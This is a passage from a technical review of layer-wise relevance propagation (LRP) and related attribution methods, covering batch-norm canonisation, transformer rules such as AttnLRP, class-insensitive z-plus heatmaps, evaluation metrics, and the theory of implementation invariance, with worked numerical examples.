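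Weiqiu You and co-authors found the opposite ranking using a different measure, leave-one-out, which masks one token at a time and records the change in the class score. On BERT with SST-2, these changes correlated with CP-LRP at 0.52 and with AttnLRP at only 0.22. On longer reviews from IMDB, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Applying CP-LRP's treatment only in the last six of BERT's twelve layers gave the highest correlation on SST-2, 0.55.

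They suggest that the softmax explains this. If all scores are large but similar, the attention looks flat and the local slope is small, although removing a token could have a large effect. However, leave-one-out is a limited measure, because if a review contains two words that each suffice for the prediction, removing either one changes little. When tokens were removed cumulatively, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST-2 (0.83 to 0.79) and CP-LRP did better on IMDB (6.75 to 6.36).

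### Equivalent ways of writing the same operation

All these tests compare rules on one fixed network. The same work by You and co-authors also tests implementation invariance directly. They start with the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at the input (2, 3, 4), which a network can compute in two steps in either order. AttnLRP's equal split gives the first two rows below, and applying its general rule for $N$ factors to a single three-way product gives the last:

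| Way of writing | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)\, x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| One product of three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Merging the two multiplications is canonisation in the sense used for BN, because both versions become the same network and receive the same explanation.

A larger test used attention without the softmax, for which $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$ are equal. Two small networks with the same weights classified digits with 85% accuracy and differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's attributions for the two correlated at 0.79, while those of Integrated Gradients were identical. Invariance did not make Integrated Gradients accurate, as its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, compared with 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP on the two versions. CP-LRP has a different problem with this pair, because it holds the attention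 matrix constant and the second version never computes one.

The result does not transfer directly to ordinary attention, where the softmax between the two products fixes their order and prevents merging them. The paper suggests canonising larger attention blocks as a promising fix, by analogy with merging batch normalisation, but does not test it.

Normalisation has the same weakness. Common PyTorch code for RMS normalisation multiplies $x_j$ by $1/r$, where $r$ is the root mean square, instead of dividing by $r$. Applying AttnLRP's product rule to this multiplication would send half of the relevance to $1/r$. In the example with (1, 7) and an output of 1.6, the components would first receive 0.1 and 0.7. The other 0.8 would flow back through the sum of squares, in the ratio 1 to 49. The result would be (0.116, 1.484) instead of (0.2, 1.4). AttnLRP avoids this only because it assigns one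 rule to the whole layer.

The level at which software attaches LRP rules matters for normalisation. DynamicLRP, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), attaches them to the elementary operations that PyTorch records during the forward pass, so it does not need a rule for each layer type. However, such a method has to recognise which operations together form a normalisation, or its result may depend on how the programmer wrote the division.

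### New rules do not make a canonical form

The `detach()` trick edits the model's code so that attention and normalisation become linear layers, but the weights of these layers depend on the input, so the result is not a canonical form. The gains in *XAI for Transformers* and *AttnLRP* are therefore evidence that better propagation rules help, and do not show whether canonisation would.

Most later work still uses propagation rules. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), the method DAVE also holds attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) passes relevance through normalisation layers unchanged. *RelP* (2025) uses transformer rules to score a language model's internal components, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier rules neglect information about each token's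 position.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a common form for different architectures. Many newer vision transformers restrict attention to windows or merge neighbouring tokens, and no rules had been published for these steps. *HiLRP* sorts the operations into four types, each with one rule: linear maps, products of activations, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements of tokens. Merging tokens, for example, is a rearrangement followed by a linear map. The sorting determines only which rule applies and does not change the network.

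When *HiLRP* extended AttnLRP to five such models without these rules, relevance either fell to exactly zero or grew several times over, but the heatmaps still located the objects well. On EfficientViT, a model with linear attention, *HiLRP*'s highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 97% of cases, compared with 55% for competing methods. *HiLRP* acknowledges that this score is weak evidence when the objects are large and centred.

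Pahde and colleagues named vision transformers as a target for future canonisation. Achtibat and colleagues took up the parameter search from that work for vision transformers, citing the grid search and choosing different gammas for different types of layer. Neither they nor Nishankar and colleagues compare a transformer's explanations before and after canonisation. A simple test would fold each layer normalisation's scale and shift into the next linear layer of a vision transformer, keep the gamma rule, and score the heatmaps before and after. Any difference in the scores would come from folding the shifts, not the scales.

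## What the quality scores measure: heatmaps that ignore the class

All the comparisons of original and canonised networks depend on quality scores, and a heatmap can score well while ignoring the class that it should explain. Excitation Backprop does this on VGG-16. In the ImageNet test by Pahde and colleagues, its random logit score is 1.00 with and without canonisation, so the heatmap for a random other class is practically the same as the original one. The localisation and faithfulness scores give little sign of this problem, as a comparison with EpsilonPlus shows (without → with canonisation):

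| Score on VGG-16, ImageNet | Excitation Backprop | EpsilonPlus |
|---|---|---|
| Random logit test, lower is better | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| Relevance rank accuracy, higher is better | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Relevance mass accuracy, higher is better | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| Faithfulness (AOPC), higher is better | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.39 |

After canonisation, the two methods have the same rank accuracy, although only EpsilonPlus responds to the class. A good localisation score therefore does not show that an explanation reflects how the network chooses between classes. If a photograph contains one object, a heatmap that marks it gets full credit, even if the heatmap would be the same for any other class.

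### Why z-plus loses the class

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traces the problem to repeated use of the z-plus rule. In each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix. Column $k$ of this matrix contains the non-negative shares that neuron $k$ passes to its inputs. Choosing a different class changes only the vector at the start of the backward pass.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two output neurons. The inputs contribute 4 and 1 to the first neuron, and 2 and 3 to the second. The z-plus shares are then

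$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let class A start with all its relevance on the first neuron and class B with all its relevance on the second. If every layer has the same matrix, the relevances are:

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.800, 0.200) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.720, 0.280) | (0.560, 0.440) |
| 4 | (0.675, 0.325) | (0.650, 0.350) |
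| 10 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.667, 0.333) |

After one layer, the two explanations disagree about which input matters more. After ten layers they are equal to three decimal places, because each layer shrinks the difference to 0.4 of its previous size. The product of the matrices approaches

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 2/3 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, here (2/3, 1/3). Multiplying the matrix by any vector therefore gives a multiple of (2/3, 1/3) too. The class can then change only the heatmap's sign or overall strength, and scaling the heatmap for display removes differences in strength.

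LRP-0 behaves differently because its shares can be negative. If the inputs contributed −2 and 3 to the second neuron, LRP-0 would assign them shares of −2 and 3, and the difference between the two explanations would grow by a factor of 2.8 per layer. LRP-0 therefore keeps the information about the class, but its heatmaps are noisy.

The layers of a real network all have different matrices, so Sixt and colleagues prove a more general theorem. Each column of the longer product is a non-negative mixture of the columns of the shorter one, so it lies inside the cone that they span. Adding a layer can therefore only narrow the cone. They show that it narrows to a single direction if the matrices approach a limit and this limit has none of the following:

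- a column of zeros
- a column with only one non-zero entry
- two columns at right angles, which for non-negative columns means that the two neurons share no inputs

The last exclusion matters for convolutions. A 1-by-1 filter mixes the channels at each position but never moves relevance between positions, so the explanations converge only within each position. Larger filters overlap and also mix positions, but more slowly than a fully connected layer.

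The theorem is about infinitely many layers, but VGG-16 has only 16 with weights. To estimate the speed of convergence, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers, treating every filter as 1-by-1. With non-negative entries, the columns converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications they agreed up to floating-point error.

Canonisation cannot fix this. The z-plus matrices of the merged layers are still non-negative, and merging BN leaves the number of convolutions unchanged.

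### Which methods failed

Sixt and colleagues tested a six-layer network for CIFAR-10 as well as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 validation images. They ran three tests:

- **Random logit:** they compared the heatmap for the correct class with that for a random class, using structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images are.
- **Random weights:** they replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps with the original.
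- **Random relevance:** they started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results at each layer. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

In the random logit test, similarities were very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In the third test, every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Even on the six-layer network, the median for z-plus was above 0.999999, so the effect does not require a deep network.

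The failing methods include Excitation Backprop and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which both use the z-plus rule, and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$. With $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$, the alpha-beta rule converged less on VGG-16, but its heatmaps were noisier. PatternAttribution, which estimates what signal each neuron responds to, also failed, although Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must fail.

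Guided Backprop fails for a different reason. It sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, so its backward pass is not a product of fixed matrices and the theorem does not apply. DeepLIFT passes because its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a rival theory of these methods and argues that earlier theories lack sufficient guarantees. It does not dispute that the methods produce clear heatmaps but are insensitive to random weights.

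### What composites repair

Composites such as EpsilonPlus avoid z-plus in the fully connected layers, so the class still affects the relevance that reaches the convolutions. Sixt and colleagues found that this only partly solves the problem on VGG-16. The relevance vectors converged as soon as they reached the layers with the alpha-beta rule. The fully connected layers could change how strongly each region appeared in the heatmap, but not which details appeared within it.

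For example, the heatmap for "cat" might be strong over a cat and weak over a dog beside it, while the heatmap for "dog" is weak over the cat and strong over the dog. The cat's whiskers would have the same strength relative to its ears in both heatmaps, even if the network uses the whiskers only to recognise cats. Such heatmaps can show which object supports a class, but they are poor evidence of which features of that object support it.

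Sixt and colleagues conclude that composites do not solve the problem on ResNet-50, because its final averaging layer sends the same relevance vector to every position. Pahde and colleagues report more encouraging results. On the canonised ResNet-50, similarity is 0.93 for Excitation Backprop and 0.60 for EpsilonPlus, although the two differ only in their rule for the single fully connected layer. The treatment of pooling may explain the disagreement. If the software divides relevance among positions according to their activations, the total relevance at each position can differ between classes.

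Another remedy is to subtract a heatmap for the other classes from the heatmap for the chosen one. This makes the result more class-specific, but Sixt and colleagues object that both heatmaps still come from the same converging product. In their example, the z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph are indistinguishable, so subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing.

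### Whether a focus on the object explains the similarity

As mentioned for DenseNet, Pahde and colleagues attribute the rise in similarity between heatmaps for different classes after canonisation to a stronger focus on the object. They also advise interpreting randomisation scores with caution.

The explanation is partly plausible. A network must use the pixels that show a dog to rule out "toaster", so the heatmaps for "dog" and "toaster" may cover the same pixels. However, features that count for "dog" may count against "toaster", and the heatmaps should then differ in sign. The z-plus rule cannot show this difference because it ignores negative contributions.

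The results only partly support the explanation. In the main ImageNet comparison, which covers four networks and three methods, similarity rises in six of the twelve cases, falls in three and stays the same in three. If a focus on the object were the cause, similarity and mass accuracy should rise or fall together. They do in six of the nine cases where similarity changes, but move in opposite directions in the other three. With EpsilonPlus on VGG-16, for example, mass accuracy rises while similarity falls.

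Excitation Backprop on Pascal VOC provides clearer counterexamples:

| Network, Pascal VOC | Random logit test | Relevance rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.98 → 0.75 | 0.28 → 0.48 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.17 → 0.47 |

Here canonisation greatly improves localisation and makes the heatmaps much more specific to the class. The fall to 0.75 is surprising given the rank-one argument, since the canonised networks use z-plus throughout. DenseNet's direct connections between distant blocks may explain it, because they let some relevance reach the early layers after passing through only a few matrices, but nobody appears to have tested this.

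The explanation addresses increases in similarity, so it does not account for Excitation Backprop on VGG-16, where the similarity is already 1.00 before canonisation.

### Objections to randomisation checks

Pahde and colleagues cite *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) for their warning about randomisation scores. That paper is about random weights rather than random logits. It shares three authors with the canonisation study, and five of its six authors helped to introduce LRP.

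Binder and colleagues begin with two kinds of test that give conflicting results. When they randomised the weights from the output down, heatmaps from Guided Backprop and LRP changed less than those from gradient methods, which counts against Guided Backprop and LRP. They also replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and recorded how far the class score fell. In this test, Guided Backprop and several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The experiments used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 with 1,000 ImageNet images.

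Their first objection is that noise does best in the random-weights test. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two heatmaps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. With variances of 1 and $C = 0.01$, two heatmaps with a covariance of 0.5 get a factor of 0.50. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of 0 and get 0.005, the best possible result unless the covariance is negative. A low similarity may therefore mean that the method responds to the weights or merely that it is noisy. Binder and colleagues show that rank correlation and squared distance have the same weakness.

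The second objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful explanation should not change completely. They give three reasons:

- If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no upper layers can make the output depend on it. When they randomised VGG-16 above layer 12, a lake surface and grass stayed irrelevant, while the outlines of a fish and a golf ball stayed visible.
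- Skip connections carry activations past the randomised weights. In ResNet-34, randomising one convolution near the output barely changed the heatmap, and the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones.
- Strong activations usually remain influential under random weights. Suppose one group of neurons has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of equal size. By their theorem, if the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's exceeds it with a probability of at most about 3%.

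These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change, but they do not justify a similarity of 1.00 in the random logit test. Noise can explain the low values for gradient methods, but not the very high values for z-plus. Some similarity is legitimate because both classes share the lower layers, but the three fully connected layers of VGG-16 still have to distinguish the classes. Binder and colleagues accept the random-weights check as a yes-or-no test of whether the explanation changes at all. By the same standard, Excitation Backprop fails the random logit test on VGG-16.

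### Localisation and robustness

The localisation scores on ImageNet are weak evidence of class sensitivity because the objects are usually central and each image has only one label. Sixt and colleagues suggest that such datasets helped to hide the fact that heatmaps can ignore the class. They suggest that the lack of a ground truth also helped to hide it, because one can always blame the network for a strange heatmap.

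Pascal VOC is a harder test because its objects are less central and its images often contain several classes. On the canonised VGG-16, Excitation Backprop, which ignores the class, has a rank accuracy of 0.41, compared with 0.47 for EpsilonPlus. But on ResNet-18 both methods score 0.41, even though Excitation Backprop's heatmaps for different classes have a similarity of 0.97. Localisation on VOC is therefore not a reliable way to detect the problem either. A more direct test would use only images with two labelled classes, explain each class in turn, and measure how much relevance moves from one object to the other.

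A heatmap can even score well on robustness because it ignores the class. A heatmap that never changed would have a sensitivity of 0, the best possible value. On VOC, Excitation Backprop's average sensitivity on the canonised VGG-16 is 0.20, against 0.51 for EpsilonPlus. This may be partly because the upper layers have little effect on Excitation Backprop's heatmaps. Sparseness is similarly ambiguous, since DenseNet's heatmaps were concentrated but unfaithful.

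### Blur and the meaning of faithfulness

Region perturbation tests the network directly, but its result depends on what replaces each region, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. They prefer blur to random colours because blur preserves the image's colours and so produces less unusual images.

Blur mainly removes texture and sharp edges. If a network recognises a goldfish by its orange colour, blurring the fish may barely lower the score, even though the heatmap correctly marks it. A heatmap that only marks edges may do well because blur changes those regions most. This may partly explain why Guided Backprop does well in the blurring test while largely ignoring the upper layers. An edge detector that never uses the network would be a useful baseline, but neither Binder and colleagues nor Pahde and colleagues include one.

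Recent work on language models raises two related problems. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts a perturbation as valid only if the model's training included or explicitly accounted for such altered inputs. Pahde and colleagues used pretrained classifiers and mention no training on partly blurred images, so their test probably fails this requirement. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that perturbation scores can be unfair if different methods' perturbations remove different amounts of information. The same could happen in images, since blurring a patch of fur removes more information than blurring a patch of sky the same size.

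Even with an agreed replacement for removed features, faithfulness has several reasonable definitions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of them are comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the highlighted features lowers the model's score, and sufficiency, which measures how much keeping only those features lowers it.

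Suppose a photograph of a dog has a class score of 10, and one explanation highlights the head while another highlights the body:

| Highlighted region | Score without it | Score with only this region | Fall on removal (higher is better) | Fall when kept alone (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Body | 6 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The body scores better on comprehensiveness, and the head scores better on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues argue that one must justify the choice by what the explanation is for. They discuss the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants, but the argument applies to heatmaps too. Region perturbation resembles comprehensiveness, so the AOPC gains from canonisation provide little evidence about whether the highlighted regions would suffice for the prediction.

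Pahde and colleagues' two faithfulness measures also sometimes disagree. With EpsilonPlus on VGG-16, canonisation raises the AOPC to 0.39 but lowers faithfulness correlation from 0.09 to 0.08. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites earlier evidence that such disagreement is common, and that the method ranked highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another. It recommends using several different measures and reporting where they conflict. *XAI-Units* (2025) adds that, without ground-truth attributions, most measures indicate only roughly how a method compares with others. An AOPC of 0.39 is therefore useful for comparing two heatmaps of the same network, but does not show that either is good.

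### Missing error bars

The lack of error bars matters most for small changes in score. Pahde and colleagues' averages are less certain than they look. They cover up to 32,000 images on ImageNet, but the images come from only 50 classes, and canonisation may affect images of the same class in similar ways.

Suppose canonisation's average effect varies between classes with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 50 classes, the standard error would be $0.05 / \sqrt{50} \approx 0.007$. VGG-16's faithfulness gain of 0.03 with EpsilonPlus would be clearly distinguishable from zero, but the gains of 0.01 with the other two methods would not. The actual variation may be smaller or larger. Pahde and colleagues could estimate it from the change in score for each class, because they explained both the original and canonised forms of each network.

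## Which invariance canonisation restores, and whether LRP needs it

One reason to canonise a network is to get better heatmaps. Pahde and colleagues add that canonisation can overcome LRP's lack of implementation invariance.

Their definition would support this claim if one could carry it out in full. They call the rewritten network "the canonical form of all models implementing the function". If canonisation turned every network that computes a function into the same network, they would all receive the same explanation under any method. But merging BN removes only the differences that come from splitting the same linear map differently between a convolution and its BN layer. For example, z-plus gave (2, 0) for the earlier convolution with a BN scale of −2 and (0, 2) for its merged equivalent. Merging turns the first network into the second, so both then receive (0, 2).

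### Neurons that cancel

Take a network that computes $y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1)$ and ignores its other input $a_2$. At $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ the output is 2, and the z-plus rule assigns (2, 0). Now add two neurons that cancel:

$$y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(4a_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(4a_2)$$

The output is unchanged for every input. At (1, 1), the output neuron now receives contributions of 2, 4 and −4. The z-plus rule drops the −4 and divides the relevance of 2 in the ratio 2 to 4, so the first input receives 2/3 and the second, which has no effect on the output, receives 4/3.

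| Rule | Without the pair | With the pair |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| z-plus | (2, 0) | (0.67, 1.33) |

Merging BN does not help, because it leaves both neurons in place. If each of the two neurons has a weight of 2 and is followed by a BN layer with a scale of 2, merging replaces these with a weight of 4, and the explanation is (2/3, 4/3) before and after. The merged network even fits Bermúdez Schettino's working definition of canonical form, since its linear layers and ReLUs alternate.

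Not all superfluous parts are harmful. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give an example of a branch that one can prune without changing the function. For inputs between 0 and 1, its last neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(y - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) - 1\big)$$

The two inner terms add up to the distance between $x$ and $y$, which is at most 1, so the neuron always outputs 0. It contributes nothing and receives no relevance under any LRP rule, so pruning it would not change the heatmap. The cancelling pair, by contrast, distorts the heatmap because its two contributions are large and only their sum is zero.

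### The difficulty of finding a unique form

A more ambitious canoniser could merge neurons that have identical incoming weights, sum their outgoing weights, and delete any merged neuron whose summed weights are all zero. This would remove the pair above. But it would miss two larger subnetworks that compute the same function with different weights and cancel in the same way, unless it could also detect that the subnetworks are equivalent.

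Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, show that checking whether two ReLU networks are equivalent is easy for one hidden layer and hard for more. They subtract one network from the other. The resulting network outputs zero everywhere exactly when the two are equivalent. With one hidden layer, an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether this difference is a linear function plus a constant. If it is, and the networks have $n$ inputs, evaluating it at $n + 1$ suitable points shows whether it is zero everywhere.

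Deciding whether two networks compute the same function is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers from two up. If someone finds an input on which the networks differ, the difference is easy to verify, but no known efficient method can establish that no such input exists. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that is positive near every satisfying assignment and zero elsewhere. For the formula "not $x_1$, and either $x_1$ or $x_2$", the network is positive only near (0, 1). Deciding whether such a network is zero everywhere therefore means deciding whether the formula has no satisfying assignment, a standard hard problem.

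If a polynomial-time procedure could turn all equivalent networks into the same form, one could test any two networks for equivalence by canonising both and comparing the results. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time procedure can test equivalence for all networks with two or more hidden layers, so none can canonise all such networks in this way.

The problem remains hard under weaker requirements. According to *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), proving that two networks' outputs differ by less than a given tolerance is still coNP-complete. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network that outputs only the sign of a final ReLU always outputs zero, even if the network has only three hidden neurons and binary inputs.

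These results concern the worst case, and ordinary networks may be easier cases. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) counts two parameter settings as equivalent if they differ only by permuting neurons and by positive rescaling, the two rewrites that leave z-plus attributions unchanged. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that, for some architectures, a part of the parameter space with non-zero volume allows no other rewrites. For a network in this part, z-plus gives the same attributions as for every equivalent network of the same architecture, so canonisation has nothing to restore. The result does not show whether training usually ends in this part of the space, and it does not cover equivalent networks with a different architecture.

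*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) also suggests that the hard cases are special. For its bottleneck architectures, it derives coNP-hardness only after dropping the assumption that the parameters are generic, meaning free of coincidences such as an exact cancelling pair.

### Rewriting rules without a canonical form

Zhang and Bölcskei describe all the ways in which ReLU networks can be equivalent, apart from certain degenerate networks. They translate a network into a formula of Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. Negation is $1 - x$, "or" is $\min(1, x + y)$ and "and" is $\max(0, x + y - 1)$. Two networks with integer weights, and with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, compute the same function exactly when one formula can be turned into the other by applying the logic's axioms a finite number of times. With additional axioms, the result extends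 to real weights.

The theorem guarantees that a chain of rewrites exists but does not provide a canonical form. Boolean circuits have a simple one, a list of every input that makes the output true. Zhang and Bölcskei point out that this does not work for ReLU networks, because their inputs are continuous and the list would be infinite. They define a normal form, but it records the network's structure so that the network can be recovered from it. Two different networks that compute the same function therefore have different normal forms.

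For networks with a single hidden layer, *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) defines a "minimal form" as the smallest element in an ordered set of equivalent parameter settings. Even for these networks, the sets do not correspond one-to-one with functions.

A unique form would also leave open which explanation is right. Zhang and Bölcskei give a pair of equivalent networks with different depths:

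$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

At $x = 0.5$, both networks output 0.5. In the shallower network on the right, only the first neuron is active, and the z-plus rule assigns all 0.5 of the relevance to $x$. In the deeper network, the inner neuron contributes −0.5 to a neuron with a bias of 1. The bias is the only positive contribution, so it receives all the relevance and $x$ receives none. LRP-0 with biases in the denominator assigns $x$ a relevance of 0.5 in both networks.

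Neither network contains BN or consecutive linear layers, so either could serve as the canonical form. Either choice would give every equivalent network the same explanation, but one would assign $x$ all the relevance and the other would assign it none. Preferring the shallower network would therefore require another reason, for example that $x$ alone determines the output.

### Guided Backprop

Merging BN can leave a method unaffected even if the method is not implementation invariant. One example is Guided Backprop, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. Pahde and colleagues left it out of their tests because canonisation does not affect it, but they also list it among the implementation-invariant methods, reasoning that these use only the gradients of the whole function.

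Canonisation does not affect Guided Backprop when BN directly follows a convolution, because there is no ReLU between the two layers. In the backward pass, multiplying by the BN scale and then by the convolution weight gives the same result as multiplying by their product.

Guided Backprop is not implementation invariant in general, because it changes the gradient at neurons inside the network. For $y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1)$ at (1, 1), it returns the ordinary gradient, (2, 0). With the cancelling pair added, gradients of 1 and −1 reach its two neurons, and the ordinary gradient for $a_2$ is $4 - 4 = 0$. Guided Backprop sets the −1 to zero and keeps the 1, so it returns (2, 4).

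Guided Backprop is not invariant under every form of canonisation. In DenseNet, canonisation swaps BN and the ReLU, which changes the point at which Guided Backprop removes negative values. In the earlier example channel, BN computes $-2x + 6$, with $x = 2$ and a following weight of 1. In the original network, a gradient of 1 passes through the ReLU and becomes −2 after BN. In the rewritten network, BN comes after the activation, so the gradient is already −2 when it reaches the activation. If the software treats the new activation like a ReLU, Guided Backprop sets this gradient to zero. The claim that canonisation does not affect Guided Backprop is therefore safe for VGG but not for DenseNet channels with a negative scale.

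### The case for the axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that credit for an output should not depend on the implementation. The cancelling pair supports their argument more strongly than their own counterexample did, because z-plus also violates a less controversial requirement. A variable must receive zero attribution if the function does not depend on it, which Hesse and colleagues list as the second part of the sensitivity axiom. Someone who accepts that explanations may vary with the implementation could still object that z-plus assigns two thirds of the relevance to $a_2$, an input that does not affect the output.

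Some developers add a penalty on attributions to the training objective, for example to stop a classifier from relying on the background. Hesse and colleagues point out that this penalty is ineffective if the attribution method misses a spurious correlation. They argue that methods that fail the axioms are likely to produce lower-quality attributions that can mislead.

If a method depends on the implementation, a network trained with a penalty on background relevance can also lower that penalty without depending less on the background. In a hypothetical example, a network computes $a_1 + a_2$, where $a_1$ is the object and $a_2$ the background. At (1, 1), the z-plus rule assigns relevances of (1, 1). If the network adds a cancelling pair to $a_1$, with contributions of 4 and −4, the rule assigns (1.67, 0.33). The penalty falls by two thirds, although the network still computes the same function.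 An implementation-invariant method would prevent this.

### The case for using the structure

Pahde and colleagues contrast this functional perspective with a message-passing one, in which neurons pass relevance to each other and the network's structure is meant to matter. On the message-passing view, (2/3, 4/3) can be informative, because the second input sends a strong signal into the network and removing one of the two added neurons would change the output by 4. This attribution might help someone prune or repair the network, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the prediction depends on.

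On the message-passing view, an explanation should describe the network's actual computation. BN is part of that computation, so there is no obvious reason to remove it before explaining the network. Someone who takes this view can still defend merging BN as a way to improve the heatmaps, but not as a way to restore an invariance they do not require.

Grégoire Montavon and colleagues, who in 2017 introduced deep Taylor decomposition (the theory behind many LRP rules), give a different argument for using the network's structure. They avoid explaining the whole function at once for reasons summarised in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022). A deep network's output is generally accurate, but its gradient is noisy, and a tiny change to the input can change the output greatly. The network also consists of many simpler functions, so one can explain each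 separately and combine the results.

There is some evidence for this. On CLEVR-XAI, z-plus located the relevant objects much better than gradient times input did. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also reduce noise, without using the network's structure. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many points near the input, and it is also invariant if it uses the same sample points for both networks. The noisy gradient is therefore a reason to average over more than one point, and it supports using LRP only to the extent that LRP gives better results than averaging or requires less computation.

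### How much deep Taylor decomposition leaves open

Sixt and Landgraf question whether deep Taylor decomposition justifies how LRP uses the network's structure. The theory explains one layer at a time by comparing a neuron's input with a root point, usually an input at which the neuron's relevance would be zero. Each input's relevance is its difference from the root point times its weight. Different root points give different LRP rules.

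For example, a neuron with inputs (1, 1), weights 3 and −1 and no bias outputs 2. Each of these three root points makes the neuron's sum zero:

| Rule | How to find the root point | Root point | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Set all inputs to zero | (0, 0) | (3, −1) |
| z-plus | Shrink only inputs with positive weights | (1/3, 1) | (2, 0) |
| $w^2$ rule | Take the nearest point where the sum is zero | (0.4, 1.2) | (1.8, 0.2) |

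All three explanations add up to 2, and the theory does not determine which is correct. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, where four axioms allow only one solution.

They prove that when the method is applied through a whole ReLU network, and the root points stay fixed under small changes to the input, the relevance is essentially the gradient times the distance from the root point. With a root point of zero, this is gradient times input. So explaining the network layer by layer does not by itself give anything more stable than the gradient, although that was its purpose.

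If the root points move with the input, the explanation can be almost anything. Each step of the method differentiates the relevance from the layer above, and that relevance contains the root point. In one dimension, a neuron with weight $w$ and root point $\tilde a(a)$ has the relevance

$$R(a) = w\,\big(a - \tilde a(a)\big), \qquad R'(a) = w\,\big(1 - \tilde a'(a)\big)$$

The slope $\tilde a'$ is a free choice. A slope of 0 gives the ordinary gradient $w$, a slope of 1 gives 0, and a slope of −1 gives $2w$. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation.

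The theory also requires each root point to lie in the same linear region as the input, which is a connected set of points where the network's gradient is constant. To test this, they compared the gradients at 1,000 random inputs and their root points in a random three-layer network. Every rule they tested produced some root points outside the region. For the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7% of root points had the same gradient as the input. They did not train the network, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that the rules always meet this requirement.

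These results weaken the theoretical support for LRP, but they do not show that its heatmaps are poor, because a rule can do well in a test even if its derivation is faulty. Sixt and Landgraf note that Montavon and colleagues advised users in 2019 to consider, when choosing rules, what kind of explanation a person finds most understandable. This advice makes the explanation depend on its reader as well as on the network, whereas under implementation invariance it should depend only on the function the network computes.

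### Different functions with the same explanation

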